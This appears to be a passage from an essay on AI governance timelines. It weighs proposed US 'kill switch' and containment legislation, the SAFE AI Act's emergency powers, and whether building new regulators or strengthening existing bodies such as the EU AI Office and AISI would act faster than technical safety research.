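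The July break-in at Hugging Face prompted a bill to let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). By October the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee also supported a "kill switch". Another congressman wanted the FRONTIER Act to cover the containment of AI models and hoped a committee would take it up in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

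None of this had produced a federal law by early December. After the September 11 attacks killed almost 3,000 people, Congress created the TSA within ten weeks, but the AI incidents of 2026 caused far less visible harm. A crisis large enough to make Congress act might also be one that a regulator should have prevented. If AI began improving itself very quickly, as Christiano fears, even ten weeks could be too long.

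The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers partly address this, because the Commerce Secretary would have them before any crisis. But the secretary would need reliable evidence about which model to halt and whether halting it would help. The testing centre is the obvious source of that evidence, so the centre's current weakness would also limit the emergency powers.

### Would technical research be any faster?

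Technical research also takes time, and nobody knows when it will succeed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent years on the theory of how to make advanced AI safe. In 2024 it turned mainly to policy because it thought the research was very unlikely to succeed in time. MIRI is unusually pessimistic, and many researchers disagree with it. But it assumed the same short timelines as the sceptics and concluded that they were a reason to work on policy.

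If researchers find a safety method that is expensive or slows a company down, some developers may not adopt it unless a regulator makes them.

A good partial answer from the sceptics is that AI tools may greatly speed up safety research but can't do much to make Congress vote sooner. Some safety methods are also useful before they are complete, while a regulator without legal powers can't compel anyone. But the same tools speed up the development of more dangerous models, so safety research might get faster and still fall further behind.

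There seems to be no good estimate of how long safety research would take to produce a method reliable enough for transformative AI. Without one, the fourth premise is a guess, and the fact that regulators are slow doesn't show that research is the better use of effort. Regulation and research also compete less than the argument suggests, mainly for the fairly small number of people who could either test models for a government or work on making them safer elsewhere. A lawyer who drafts penalty rules would not otherwise be doing machine learning research, and AISI's technical staff do safety research as part of their jobs.

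### New bodies or stronger existing ones?

This timeline applies to a regulator that has to wait for a new law and then hire most of its staff. Anyone who accepts Legg's forecast and thinks late regulation is useless has a good reason not to spend the next two years designing such an agency. That reason is much weaker for someone who expects AGI in the 2030s or thinks a late regulator could still do a lot of good.

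Existing bodies have completed many of the slow steps. The EU AI Office can demand information and impose fines now, but it mainly lacks staff. It plans to fill about 40 more enforcement jobs during 2027, which could make a difference before the date in Legg's forecast. AISI has strong technical staff but no legal powers, so Parliament would have to pass a law before AISI could compel a developer to do anything.

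The American testing centre lacks a permanent leader, a secure legal basis and enough money. The administration could appoint a leader without waiting for Congress. Congress would normally have to approve more funding, but the centre could start hiring as soon as the money arrived.

The SAFE AI Act falls between creating a new agency and strengthening an existing one. Hashim and colleagues describe the regulator in all three bills as new, but they report that the SAFE draft would give the testing centre (formerly CAISI) the power to limit how fast models improve. If the centre became the regulator, Congress could fund it before the bill passed, and its staff could prepare tests and draft standards while lawmakers were still negotiating. Hiring time would then matter much less, but the centre still couldn't use most of its new powers until 18 months after the vote.

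Strengthening an existing body also means accepting whoever controls it, and new leaders can stop most of its work within weeks, as they did at the CFPB in 2025. Hiring more testers at the American centre would help the government understand new models, but the centre no longer publishes its research, so the public would not know whether officials had acted on the testers' findings.
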